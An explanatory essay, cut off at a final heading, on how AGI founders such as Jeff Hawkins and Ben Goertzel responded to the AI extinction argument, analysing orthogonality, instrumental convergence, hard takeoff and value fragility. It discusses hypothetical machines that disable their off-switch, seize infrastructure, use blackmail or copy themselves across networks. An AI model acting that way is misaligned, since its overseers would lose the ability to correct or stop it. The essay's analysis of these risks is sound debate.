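# What the founders of early alternative AGI companies thought about AI catastrophe

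## The companies, their founders and the argument they were answering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, several small companies set out to build one using methods other than deep learning. Deep learning, which now dominates the field, involves training large neural networks on large amounts of data. Some of the companies tried to copy the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. Others combined many kinds of algorithm in one program, or planned to teach a machine one skill at a time.

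Over roughly the same years, a handful of writers, most of them outside these companies, developed an argument that AGI could wipe out humanity. If they are right, AGI is an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term "catastrophic risk" also includes very large harms short of that. The companies' founders disagreed about the argument with these writers and with one another.

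### The companies

| Company | Founders | Years | Route to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Ben Goertzel and others | Late 1990s to 2001 | Many software agents sharing one network of knowledge |
| Novamente | Goertzel | From 2001 | Logic, learning and evolution in one architecture |
| OpenCog | Goertzel | From 2008 | Open-source successor to Novamente's design |
| SingularityNET | Goertzel and others | From 2017 | Online market in which AI programs trade services |
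| Numenta | Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George, Donna Dubinsky | From 2005 | Reverse-engineering the neocortex |
| Vicarious | Scott Phoenix, Dileep George | 2010 to 2022 | Brain-inspired models that learn from little data |
| GoodAI | Marek Rosa | From 2014 | Gradual build-up of reusable skills |

Of these founders, Goertzel, a mathematician, has made the longest series of attempts at AGI. His approach, integrative AGI, is based on the view that general intelligence requires several algorithms working on the same store of knowledge, so that when one gets stuck another can help. In OpenCog, the store is a large graph of concepts and relations. A logic engine draws uncertain inferences over it, an evolutionary method produces small programs, and another process determines which parts of the graph get attention.

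Part of OpenCog's first money came from the Singularity Institute (SIAI), the research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky that developed the extinction argument and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Goertzel recalled in an October 2010 post on the site of the IEET, a futurist think tank, that Novamente and SIAI jointly paid for the project's start in 2008. While the funding lasted, he held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only work he directed there. SingularityNET has since backed a rewrite of the system called OpenCog Hyperon.

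Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, a handheld computer, before he moved into AI. According to STVP's Stanford profile, *Jeff Hawkins*, he published his theory of the neocortex in the 2004 book *On Intelligence* and founded Numenta a year later to turn it into technology. The current version of the theory, the Thousand Brains Theory, holds that the neocortex consists of thousands of similar units that each learn their own models of objects and reach agreement by voting.

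*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes how this works in software. Each unit senses only one small patch of the world and stores what it senses at locations in a reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the object. A single unit can recognise a coffee cup only by moving across it, as a person would with one fingertip. Many units sensing at once can combine their results and recognise the cup without moving. A unit can also output a goal-state, which other units break down into simpler ones or the motor system acts on directly.

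In January 2025 Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project would become an independent nonprofit, with Viviane Clay as director, seven other full-time staff, and Hawkins as research advisor and board member. Numenta, with about twenty employees, now applies its neuroscience to deep learning, mainly by making the Transformer models behind today's chatbots cheaper to run. The nonprofit is continuing the original plan. Its quarterly review, *2026/04* (2026), lists 197 merged code changes for the first three months of the year and a working prototype that links the system to a physics simulator.

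Dileep George left Numenta to found Vicarious with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (High, 2016) reports that Phoenix was aiming for a program that has the sensory experiences of a human from birth to adulthood, learns the same concepts and ends up with the same abilities. *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (World Economic Forum, 2015), an interview about the company, describes the neural networks of rival groups as "very coarse approximations of the brain".

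Vicarious never reached its target. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, reported its sale in May 2022 to Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic, which took Phoenix and most of the business, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind. On 25 February 2026, Google absorbed Intrinsic, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI* (2026). The same day, McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George would run AGI research at Astera, a funder that has committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired AI over the coming decade.

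Marek Rosa funded GoodAI, in Prague, with the earnings of his video-game studio. He and Feyereisl set out the company's theory in a short 2016 position paper, *Consolidating the Search for General AI*. They treat intelligence as a tool for searching for solutions to problems, and define it as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search, diversify it and steer it towards more promising areas. Each skill should help in learning the next, so by their standard a program that plays chess well but carries nothing over from simpler games has not solved chess. GoodAI planned a "School for AI" to teach skills in order, an institute to compare different groups' roadmaps to AGI, and a prize worth millions of dollars for an agent that learns gradually. The stated purpose was to speed up the search, and the paper does not discuss danger. By 2024 the company was working on language-model agents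 with long-term memory, which was much closer to the mainstream.

### The extinction argument

The argument has no single canonical text. In his 2010 post, Goertzel complained that he could find no clear statement of it and had to assemble one himself. This was a fair complaint at the time, because Bostrom's systematic versions came out only in 2012 and 2014. In its mature form, the argument has four premises.

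1. A capable machine can have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give such a machine reasons to resist shutdown and to gain resources.
3. Human values are hard to specify, so the goal its makers give it will probably differ from what they want.
4. Its ability may rise too fast for people to correct the mistake.

Together they imply that whoever first builds an advanced AGI, even with the best intentions, has a serious chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky's circle therefore concluded that nobody should build one unless it is a provably Friendly AI, meaning that its design has been shown in advance, by argument or proof, to stay safe for humans.

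The claim about goals is called the orthogonality thesis, a name the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. His stock example, from 2003, is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky had made a related point in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds and we have no grounds for assuming that a machine will land in it. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are.

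Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable agents with many different final goals will have the same sub-goals. It comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented at the first of the AGI conferences Goertzel founded. Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system will tend to protect itself, guard its goals against change, improve itself and acquire resources, unless its designers counter these tendencies. Bostrom generalised the list in 2012.

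A small calculation shows why the content of the goal hardly matters. Suppose a machine assigns value *V* to reaching its goal. It succeeds with probability *p* if it keeps running and with a lower probability *q* if someone switches it off, which will happen with probability *s*. Disabling the switch costs it *c*. Then disabling the switch pays whenever

*s*(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

The inequality holds whether the goal is paperclips or a cure for cancer, provided that the machine has a *V*, it plans ahead, and *p* is larger than *q*. For some goals, *p* is not larger than *q*. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who restated the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposed machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore have a reason to let themselves be switched off. Hawkins discussed the book at a research meeting in August 2020 and, paraphrasing it, said that a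 machine with an objective will "always" find a way to stop people from interfering. A reader on the Numenta forum objected that this was too strong, since an objective such as doing whatever the human overseer wants would be an exception. The reader was right, and the argument should be judged as a claim about "most goals".

The difficulty of specifying values is mainly Yudkowsky's theme. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he argued that what people care about has many parts, and that leaving out just one can ruin the result. A machine that had every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated endlessly. Russell made the point more technically in 2014. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective mentions only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those others may be something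 we care about. For instance, if a delivery company tells its routing software only to minimise time, the software may choose routes that use far more fuel. Both arguments describe goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues an aim that differs from what its makers or users want.

What remains is speed. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky built on this in the 2008 chapter, and the futurists' term for the feared version is a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability through self-improvement that leaves people no time to correct anything. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the matter as a ratio:

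rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the next gain is to get. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, that effort grows with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. People who disagree about hard takeoff mostly disagree about recalcitrance, which nobody had measured when these founders formed their views.

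The premises support different parts of the argument, so rejecting one does not always remove the danger. Without a fast takeoff, people might still build a machine that resists correction, but they would probably meet weaker ones first and could learn from them. Without instrumental convergence, a machine with a badly specified goal does the wrong thing until someone turns it off. Hawkins and Goertzel can therefore both reject the conclusion while agreeing on little else.

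### Four kinds of harm

Extinction through a misaligned AGI would be an accident, and could happen even if its builders were conscientious. Much of the founders' disagreement concerns other dangers, and a founder who is calm about one may worry a good deal about another. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a wide range of long-standing concerns under one heading, from loss of control to extinction.

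Hawkins's position on accidents makes an exception for self-replication. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a blog post that reproduces a trade-press account of one of his talks, reports that he assured the audience that AI is not inherently dangerous but said that the ability to self-replicate is.

Misuse requires none of the four premises, because a person with bad aims can do harm with an obedient machine that has no goals of its own. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he was "a lot more worried" about people using early AGI for mass destruction than about hard takeoffs. Numenta also faced the question of misuse when it released its brain-inspired code to the public. Its chief executive, Subutai Ahmad, told the Reuters reporter Nellis that the company would watch how others used the technology and that its response would depend on how it matured.

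An AI race is a competition to build powerful AI first, in which developers may cut safety work to save time. A race makes accidents and misuse more likely, and it can do so even if every developer accepts the extinction argument, because each may fear that a less careful rival will win.

In a gradual loss of control, companies and governments hand decisions to machines one at a time, with no decisive moment. Each handover makes sense on its own terms, but eventually people can no longer take the decisions back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, covers this in full, but it appeared well after most of the founders had formed their opinions. This scenario requires neither a hard takeoff nor a machine that plots against anyone, so an answer to Yudkowsky may not address it.

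### Which premise each founder disputes

The disagreement is narrower than its tone sometimes suggests. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a debate between Goertzel and Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, begins with a list of points they agree on, including that humanity is on a risky course in general.

Hawkins disputes the premise of instrumental convergence, because he thinks an intelligent machine is like a map and has no goals to defend unless somebody adds them. Goertzel, in his post against what he named the "Scary Idea", allows that a mind picked at random might well be unfriendly, but he denies that human values are fragile and doubts that a hard takeoff could come without long warning. Rosa is not known for attacking any of the four, and GoodAI went on to fund work on safety and on the AI race. Phoenix disputed the urgency more than the logic, telling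 ZDNet in *The ghost in the machine* that AI might need more safety work "at some time in the future" but that research was still at a very early stage. George doubts that AI will become capable faster than people can correct it, because he expects AGI to develop gradually enough for them to notice problems and adapt.

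## Jeff Hawkins: intelligence without goals of its own

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins answers the extinction argument in a chapter of about ten pages. Much of its reasoning comes from the previous chapter, which explains how he would build an intelligent machine. He complains that people who fear AI have not worked out what intelligence is. He thinks that once they understand how the brain produces it, they will see that intelligence is harmless on its own and that the danger comes from what people do with it.

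The fear also struck Hawkins as sudden. When Numenta started, it did market research and found that almost everyone disliked the term "artificial intelligence", and companies would not use it for their products. He writes that within about ten years, pundits went from saying AI might never happen to saying it was likely to kill everyone soon.

### Why a map has no goals

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of a water bottle he had never picked up before. He knew that the cap would turn and that the plastic would make a small noise as it came apart. If the bottle had felt hot, he would have been surprised and learned where his model was wrong. An architect's model of a house similarly lets people work out how far the garage is from the swimming pool before anyone builds either. These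 models help with predicting and planning, but they don't favour one plan over another.

In people, the model is in the neocortex, or "new brain", which makes up about 70 per cent of the brain's volume. The rest, which Hawkins calls the "old brain", handles breathing, hunger, sex and emotion. He told another podcaster, Guy Kawasaki, that the neocortex controls no muscles directly and has to work through the older regions. People can decide to hold their breath, for example, but the old brain makes them breathe when they run short of oxygen.

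The book compares the neocortex to a map. A general can use a map to plan how to destroy an army, and a trader can use the same map to exchange goods. Hawkins accepts that some maps are better for war and others for trade. But he says the desire to fight or trade comes from the person using the map, just as desires in the brain come from its older regions.

Hawkins also has an engineering reason for thinking machines will lack human drives. The old brain has many separate organs, such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus, each with its own design. The neocortex is mostly copies of one small circuit, the cortical column, and a human has about 150,000 of them. Once engineers can build one column, they can add more fairly easily, but to give a machine human emotions they would have to recreate the old organs one by one. A developer in a hurry would therefore leave the emotions out, and nobody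 would add greed or jealousy by accident.

Hawkins argues that intelligence is a learned model, which can show how to reach a place but gives no reason to go there. In animals, the reasons come from older brain regions, which evolution shaped for survival and reproduction. Engineers do not need to copy those regions, so he concludes that a machine will have only the goals they give it, and a dangerous one only if somebody builds it in.

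Most of this is plausible, and much of it is compatible with the extinction argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, but he concludes that intelligence brings no good goals, while Hawkins concludes that it brings no bad ones. The last step of Hawkins's argument is weak because even if goals have to come from designers, the designers may not get the goals they meant to install.

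### Putting goals in

The machines Hawkins proposes to build would have goals. They need three parts: a body with movable sensors, some equivalent of parts of the old brain, and an equivalent of the neocortex. The body can be virtual, as in a program that moves from one web page to another. The old-brain part supplies basic movements, safeguards and motivation. Without motivation, he says, a team of construction robots sent to Mars might lie in the sun all day charging their batteries.

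To show how motivation works in an animal, Hawkins imagines a conversation between the two parts of the brain. The old brain reports hunger. The neocortex replies that there is food in two places, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, but it has no preference between them. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that raise the heart rate and others that act directly on the neocortex to steer it away from the field. An engineer building an intelligent machine would have to design a mechanism that does the old brain's job. The machine's goals could be fixed, like hunger, or learned, like ideas about a successful life. Hawkins wants them built on top of safety rules like the first two of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which require a robot not to harm people and to obey their orders.

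Hawkins gives automatic braking as an example of a safety rule. His car normally responds to the pedals, but if it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, it brakes regardless of what he does. He expects intelligent machines to have similar safeguards and considers them ordinary product design. When Fridman suggested that AI systems would sometimes say no to people, Hawkins agreed, because engineers would program them to. He denied only that a machine would refuse for purposes of its own.

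The comparison with braking works for simple machines. A car's brakes are reliable partly because nothing else in the car has a goal that braking would frustrate, or knows that the brakes exist. An intelligent machine, by Hawkins's definition, learns a model of whatever it deals with, and that could include its own safeguards. If a safeguard blocks the machine's goal, the model will include that too. The engineers then need to design a goal system that leaves the safeguard alone, which is much harder than designing a brake.

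### The two improbabilities

Hawkins responds to the standard stories about goal misalignment, including the paper-clip machine and the older tale of a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He argues that such a disaster requires two improbable things. The machine must accept our first request but ignore later ones, and it must be able to seize enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it.

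On the first, he asks why anyone would design such a machine. He compares it to a self-driving car that accepts a destination and then ignores any request to stop or go elsewhere. The designers would also have to make it lock its doors and disconnect the steering wheel, brake pedal and power button. He had reacted similarly to Russell's *Human Compatible* at the research meeting in August 2020. He said he might pursue a goal aggressively himself but would say OK if someone asked him to stop, and he found it hard to believe that a machine wouldn't do the same.

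As for the second, a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport, which a rogue car does not have. Hawkins accepts that a machine could use blackmail. If it were in charge of nuclear weapons, it could threaten to use them, and if it controlled most of the internet, it could threaten chaos. But he points out that people have the same worry about other people, which is why no single person or entity controls the internet and why launching a nuclear missile takes several people. He wants similar care with machines.

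The off-switch inequality given earlier, *s*(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*, does not apply to a bare model of the world, which assigns no value *V* to any goal. It does apply to the Mars robots, because Hawkins gives them a goal, so his argument about them depends on his two improbabilities. If a machine's goal is to do whatever its user last asked, a request to stop does not lower its chance of success, so *p* − *q* is zero. If resisting people would mean taking over the world's infrastructure, the cost *c* is enormous.

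The trouble with the first improbability is that a machine can defy people without anyone designing it to. Suppose a car's only goal is to reach an address. A request to stop could keep it from getting there, so *p* is larger than *q*, although no engineer decided that the car should ignore its passenger. Hawkins treats obedience as what a machine will do unless someone interferes with it, while Russell treats it as something that engineers have to achieve and might get slightly wrong. It is also unclear whom the machine should obey. At the 2020 meeting Subutai Ahmad, Hawkins's colleague at Numenta, said that a machine that listened to any random person would be very dangerous.

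Whether Hawkins's second condition is improbable depends on how people behave in the future. He writes that no machine can take over the world's resources "unless we let it", but we might let it. A gradual loss of control would meet this condition without any machine seizing anything. Hawkins sensibly advises people to be careful, but his advice is not evidence that they will follow it.

Resisting being stopped would also make a machine more likely to gather resources, because it would have a reason to do so that an obedient machine lacks. If each behavior had a probability of one in ten, the probability of both would therefore be more than one in a hundred, the figure for independent events. Hawkins gives no probabilities, and even one in a hundred would be a high risk of extinction.

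### Why he expects no intelligence explosion

Hawkins also argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and this argument relies more on his theory of learning. He grants that silicon could think very fast, because a neuron needs at least five milliseconds to do anything useful and transistors can operate almost a million times faster. But he thinks most knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which faster thinking does not speed up. Robots on Mars could plan quickly, but they would have to drill holes in metal at the ordinary speed. An artificial neuroscientist would still have to wait for someone to train the rats. Astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years to learn how common planets are around other stars.

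A simple formula captures the point. Suppose that a share *f* of a project's time goes into physical work that nobody can hurry, and that the rest is thinking, which becomes *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

If *f* is one fifth and *k* is a million, the factor is just under five. This fits Hawkins's guess that intelligent machines might prepare Mars for people several times faster than people could, though not a million times faster. If *f* is one hundredth, the factor is almost a hundred. The factor therefore depends heavily on the field, and Hawkins names mathematics and exploring the web as fields where machines could learn much faster than people. Software is the field that matters most for self-improvement, and much of it is more like mathematics than like training rats. But software still needs test runs, and Hawkins says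 that his team's simulations take days.

He also doubts that greater size alone would give a machine extraordinary powers. The main visual area of the neocortex can be twice as large in one person as in another, and the person with the larger area sees finer detail but has no superpower. He allows that more regions, connected in more complex ways, could give machines a deeper understanding than ours, just as our larger neocortex lets us understand more deeply than a monkey. But new columns start out empty, and he writes that there is no knob for adding knowledge like the one a cook turns to add heat.

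The chapter on building machines contains a good argument against this. Every person has to learn the world from scratch, but engineers could train one construction robot for years, copy what it had learned into a dozen others, and reprogram all of them the next day. The slow learning would have to happen only once. Copies could also run experiments in parallel. This wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion within days, but it weakens his claim that nothing will happen rapidly.

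Hawkins goes further and calls superhuman intelligence impossible. He takes the term to mean outperforming people at every task, including flying every aircraft and knowing the history of every culture. He argues that no machine could do this because the world keeps changing and someone will always have discovered something the machine doesn't know. This is probably true, but it has little bearing on the risk, because a machine could be dangerous if it were much better than people at only the few things that decide a conflict.

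### What he does fear

Hawkins next considers the objection that indigenous peoples also felt secure until foreigners arrived with better technology, so our own sense of security may be unreliable. He sees some truth in this, and agrees that some machines will be smarter and faster than people. But he blames the destruction on the invaders' greed, desire for fame and desire to dominate, which he attributes to the old brain, rather than on their intelligence. He adds that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did.

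The example does show that mass death requires neither intelligence nor hatred, since bacteria and viruses kill people without having either. The extinction argument doesn't assume that a machine would feel greed or anger, and the paper-clip machine has no emotions.

Hawkins takes the example as a warning about self-replication, which he has given since at least the 2014 talk reported in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*. In the book he separates replication, motivation and intelligence, which he thinks people confuse. Anything that copies itself is dangerous, and a virus needs no intelligence to wipe out humanity. Motivation also arose through replication, because animals with certain drives left more offspring and so spread those drives. Hawkins therefore concludes that a machine that neither copies itself nor evolves will not suddenly develop a wish to dominate anyone. By the same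 reasoning, machines that did copy themselves, with variations, might acquire drives that no engineer chose.

Hawkins told Fridman that he was "scared as hell" of self-replication, and that nobody should ever create a self-replicating system. Fridman pointed out that factories that build robots with less and less human help would be profitable. Hawkins answered that true self-replication means nothing else takes part. A factory that built factories would have to mine its own materials, find its own energy and run the whole supply chain, and he did not expect anyone to manage this in the next hundred years. He said governments should regulate companies if they were tempted to try.

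That is a good argument about hardware, but software can replicate without mined materials, and a program that can reach another computer may be able to copy itself there. Hawkins knows this, since he mentions computer viruses that could bring down the internet. Yet he also counts easy copying among the great advantages of intelligent machines. His position depends on only people making the copies, which they would have to enforce separately for every machine with network access.

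Misuse also worries Hawkins. His book mentions governments tracking people, propaganda, interference in elections, and autonomous weapons that someone could deploy by the tens of thousands. He opposes a ban on AI research, partly because he thinks humanity may need intelligent machines to survive, and calls for enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons. He does not expect misuse of AI to kill everyone, and says that designing new viruses and bacteria would be a surer way to do that. But AI could help with that too. Elsewhere in the book, Hawkins imagines a machine that works inside cells and understands proteins as well as people understand coffee cups. Such a machine would greatly benefit medicine, but it could also help someone design a virus.

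### Knowledge of the mechanism

Hawkins's most persistent critic was the writer Sam Harris, who interviewed him on his podcast on 9 July 2021. *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris 2021) lists the alignment problem and the difference between bad outcomes and existential risk among their topics. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about the conversation, describes how Harris "pounded away" at Hawkins. According to the post, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was going on inside them, and that with so much complexity there must be countless ways to get into serious trouble despite everyone's best efforts.

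Hawkins answered that people who worry about this confuse an intelligent machine with a human being, when it would be much more like a smart computer. People could put bad things into computers, he said, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". The blogger was not reassured, since a norm against building bad machines protects people only while everyone follows it. A simpler objection is that Hawkins mostly addressed intentions, when Harris was asking about mistakes. Carmakers do sell bad cars, though rarely on purpose, and they often discover the fault only after people have driven the cars for some time.

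Hawkins gave Fridman his own account of the dispute. Harris had used the word "intuition", which Hawkins thought was central to their disagreement. Hawkins said he was not relying on intuition, because he was describing something he understood and was building. He compared it to designing a computer. An engineer cannot predict everything people will do with a computer, but knows that no program will ever add another register (a small storage unit in the processor) to the hardware. In the same way, Hawkins was sure that an artificial neocortex would not develop a desire to live.

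Knowledge of a mechanism should count for more than general unease, and few of the people who feared AI in 2021 had a design of their own. But Hawkins knew less about the mechanism than he implied. He writes in the book that he and his colleagues are far from having a complete theory of the brain. In the same interview he said that he worried "all the time" about where he might be wrong, including whether each column is an independent modelling system. His predictions about the project have also been too confident. At the 2014 talk he said that his field would finish reverse-engineering the neocortex in less than five years, but the work continues more than a decade later.

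Even if Hawkins is wrong about the columns, he could still be right that the neocortex has no goals. The bigger problem is that he was describing only one component. The machine that people worry about would also have a body, access to other systems and something to supply its goals, and he describes the last of these only in outline. Fridman raised a version of this problem with the example of Twitter's recommendation algorithm. Engineers could understand how it worked and still fail to foresee what it would do to society when millions of people used it. Hawkins agreed that AI was dangerous in this way and said that he was "totally worried" about it, but he did not count it as an existential risk created by the AI itself.

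### The view after ChatGPT

Hawkins's position has changed very little since the 2014 talk. In *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta*, a Recode podcast episode from June 2016, both founders explain why nobody should fear that machines will take over the world. In the 2021 book, Hawkins added the detailed reasoning but reached the same conclusion.

Hawkins kept his view of AI risk after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which led many other people to reconsider theirs. Sima asked him in a later interview, *AI will not destroy humanity*, whether AI threatened humanity's survival. He named misinformation and warfare as problems, but said that he saw no "direct existential risk" and referred readers to his book. His answers seem to have been considered, because at least one of them also appears in a question-and-answer piece on Numenta's website, which a forum user quotes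 in *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*.

He also told Sima that chatbots know only the statistics of text, and that ChatGPT would always be limited because it could not move about and interact with the world. This gave him a second reason for calm, since he thought the systems that frightened people were not intelligent. This reason is weaker than the first. According to the book, a body can be virtual, and a program that learns by moving around the internet has one. Language models that browse websites and operate software therefore have at least part of what he said ChatGPT lacked, although they do not store knowledge in the reference frames he considers essential.

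In another interview, *AI Isn't Intelligent* on Life with Machines, Hawkins described deep learning as pattern matching and predicted that AI modelled on the brain would eventually surpass human intelligence. He is not known to have said anything new about extinction in 2025 or 2026.

### Machines that outlive us

Hawkins told Fridman that, for him, the point of life is to acquire knowledge, and that in the distant future intelligent machines could carry human knowledge to places where people cannot live. He compared these machines to children, who are independent of their parents and outlive them but pass on some of their knowledge. He thought the machines would be conscious, though very different from us. According to a Siemens report on one of his talks, spreading human knowledge this way is his main reason for building intelligent machines, though he admitted that it sounds like science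 fiction. He returned to the theme in an episode of Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" series titled *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*.

Hawkins does not want these machines to replace people. When Fridman asked whether he would accept the end of the human species if machines preserved and extended its knowledge, he said that he did not want humans to die out, but that if they did, he would feel better knowing their knowledge had survived. He thinks often of the dinosaurs, who raised their young and fought to stay alive for tens of millions of years, and whom nobody would know about if people had not found their bones. As a cheaper way to leave a record of humanity, he suggests satellites around the Sun carrying an updated copy of Wikipedia, and objects in orbit that dim the Sun's light in an unnatural pattern, so that distant astronomers could tell someone had once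 lived here.

Hawkins's argument that AI will not kill us does not depend on these hopes, but they do affect how bad he thinks extinction would be. Someone who values human lives above all would find little comfort in a machine that remembered them. The hopes are also hard to reconcile with his theory that intelligence has no desires of its own. In a passage that Richard Dawkins quotes in the foreword, Hawkins asks whether we want our future to be driven by our genes or by "intelligence and its desire to understand the world". If his theory is right, someone would have to give that desire to a machine sent to explore the galaxy, and the machine would have to keep it long after anyone could correct it.

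## Ben Goertzel: rebuttals of the extinction argument

Goertzel knew the people he was arguing with much better than Hawkins did. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's AGI company in New York, and tried to persuade the staff to stop their work, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls in his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to build his own AGI. Yudkowsky later contributed a chapter on safe AGI to a book Goertzel published in 2005.

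The 2025 essay places Goertzel's time as the Singularity Institute's Director of Research in the "early aughts". His 2010 account ties it to the joint funding of OpenCog in 2008, and is probably more accurate since it was written much closer to the events. The relationship cooled after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader and the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its work. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

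### The "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel blogged about OpenCog in 2010, many commenters influenced by SIAI said they hoped the project would fail before it killed everyone. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of an AGI's safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel answered in the October 2010 post on the IEET site. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out everyone in the worst case, and thought that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could too, but he denied that the worst case was likely.

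He reconstructed the argument for the Scary Idea from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon turn into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
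4. A hard takeoff will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He called the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible", though he wasn't convinced. He thought very intelligent minds might come to feel a connection with the universe that stops them from crushing others, but he was no more confident of this than of the opposite.

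Goertzel's better objection was that nobody plans to pick a mind at random. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he recalled a class he taught at Rutgers in 2010, where Anna Salamon of SIAI told the students that an AGI built without a theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that he wanted to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and raise it caringly among people. According to Goertzel, she then retreated to saying that people should take great care even if the risk of extinction was small.

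Goertzel was right that we can learn little from the odds for a random mind about a mind that people design and teach. Kaj Sotala, who worked for SIAI, agreed but tried to supply a better argument. In the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Sotala (2012) argued that even a machine raised kindly, as Goertzel described, would probably turn out unfriendly. Such a machine has to learn human concepts from human behaviour, but the same behaviour fits many different concepts. People cannot fully define the concepts they use, and they cannot read the machine's concepts to check them directly. The machine might therefore agree with its teachers in every case they test but disagree in cases nobody has thought of. Sotala's example was a machine that understands almost everything correctly but has a different concept of time, and destroys humanity as a result.

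A reader objected that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would work out what its makers meant. Sotala replied that a machine doesn't interpret its programming as an instruction, because the programming is what the machine is. People who learn why evolution gave them hunger don't stop feeling hungry when eating no longer serves evolution's purpose. This good answer makes the draft a stronger challenge to Goertzel than any argument about random minds. The draft is weakest where it moves from a small difference in concepts to a catastrophe. People's concepts also differ, and this usually leads to ordinary disputes. A catastrophe would require a machine that is both powerful and inclined to push its goals to extremes, and Goertzel doubts that AGI has to be like that.

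Goertzel responds to the argument that human values are fragile by saying that they have changed throughout history, already take many forms and are "fairly robust". This misses Yudkowsky's point, which is about a machine that lacks part of what people care about. The changes in values since the Stone Age all occurred in people with much the same brains. Later in the post, Goertzel describes human value as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and says that people grasp it mainly through experience and empathy. He argues from this that nobody could prove an AGI safe, because nobody can define safety precisely enough. But if values are that hard to define, a programmer is also more likely to get them wrong. Goertzel would instead teach an AGI values through interaction, which he admits offers no guarantee.

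Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. His optimism therefore concerns the years before human-level AGI. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) expects rapid progress after that. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a Singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence, in 2045. Goertzel thought the gap would be much shorter than sixteen years.

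Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff without a proof of safety was to end well or badly. He thought the probability would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

The risk of extinction from a hard takeoff is the probability that one happens multiplied by the probability that it would then cause extinction. Goertzel says that he knows neither number, so he can reject the claim that extinction by this route is nearly certain, but he can't conclude that the risk is small, and in 2010 he mostly avoids doing so.

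He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a computer program cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave, because it depends on assumptions about physics that scientists may later revise. He also suspected that any mind with high general intelligence and limited computing power has to be somewhat unpredictable. His GOLEM design might come close to provable safety, but it needs far too much computing power to build. If he is right, a rule against building AGI without a proof amounts to a permanent ban. For Goertzel this is a reason to drop the rule, though someone who accepts the extinction argument could support the ban.

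### What delay costs

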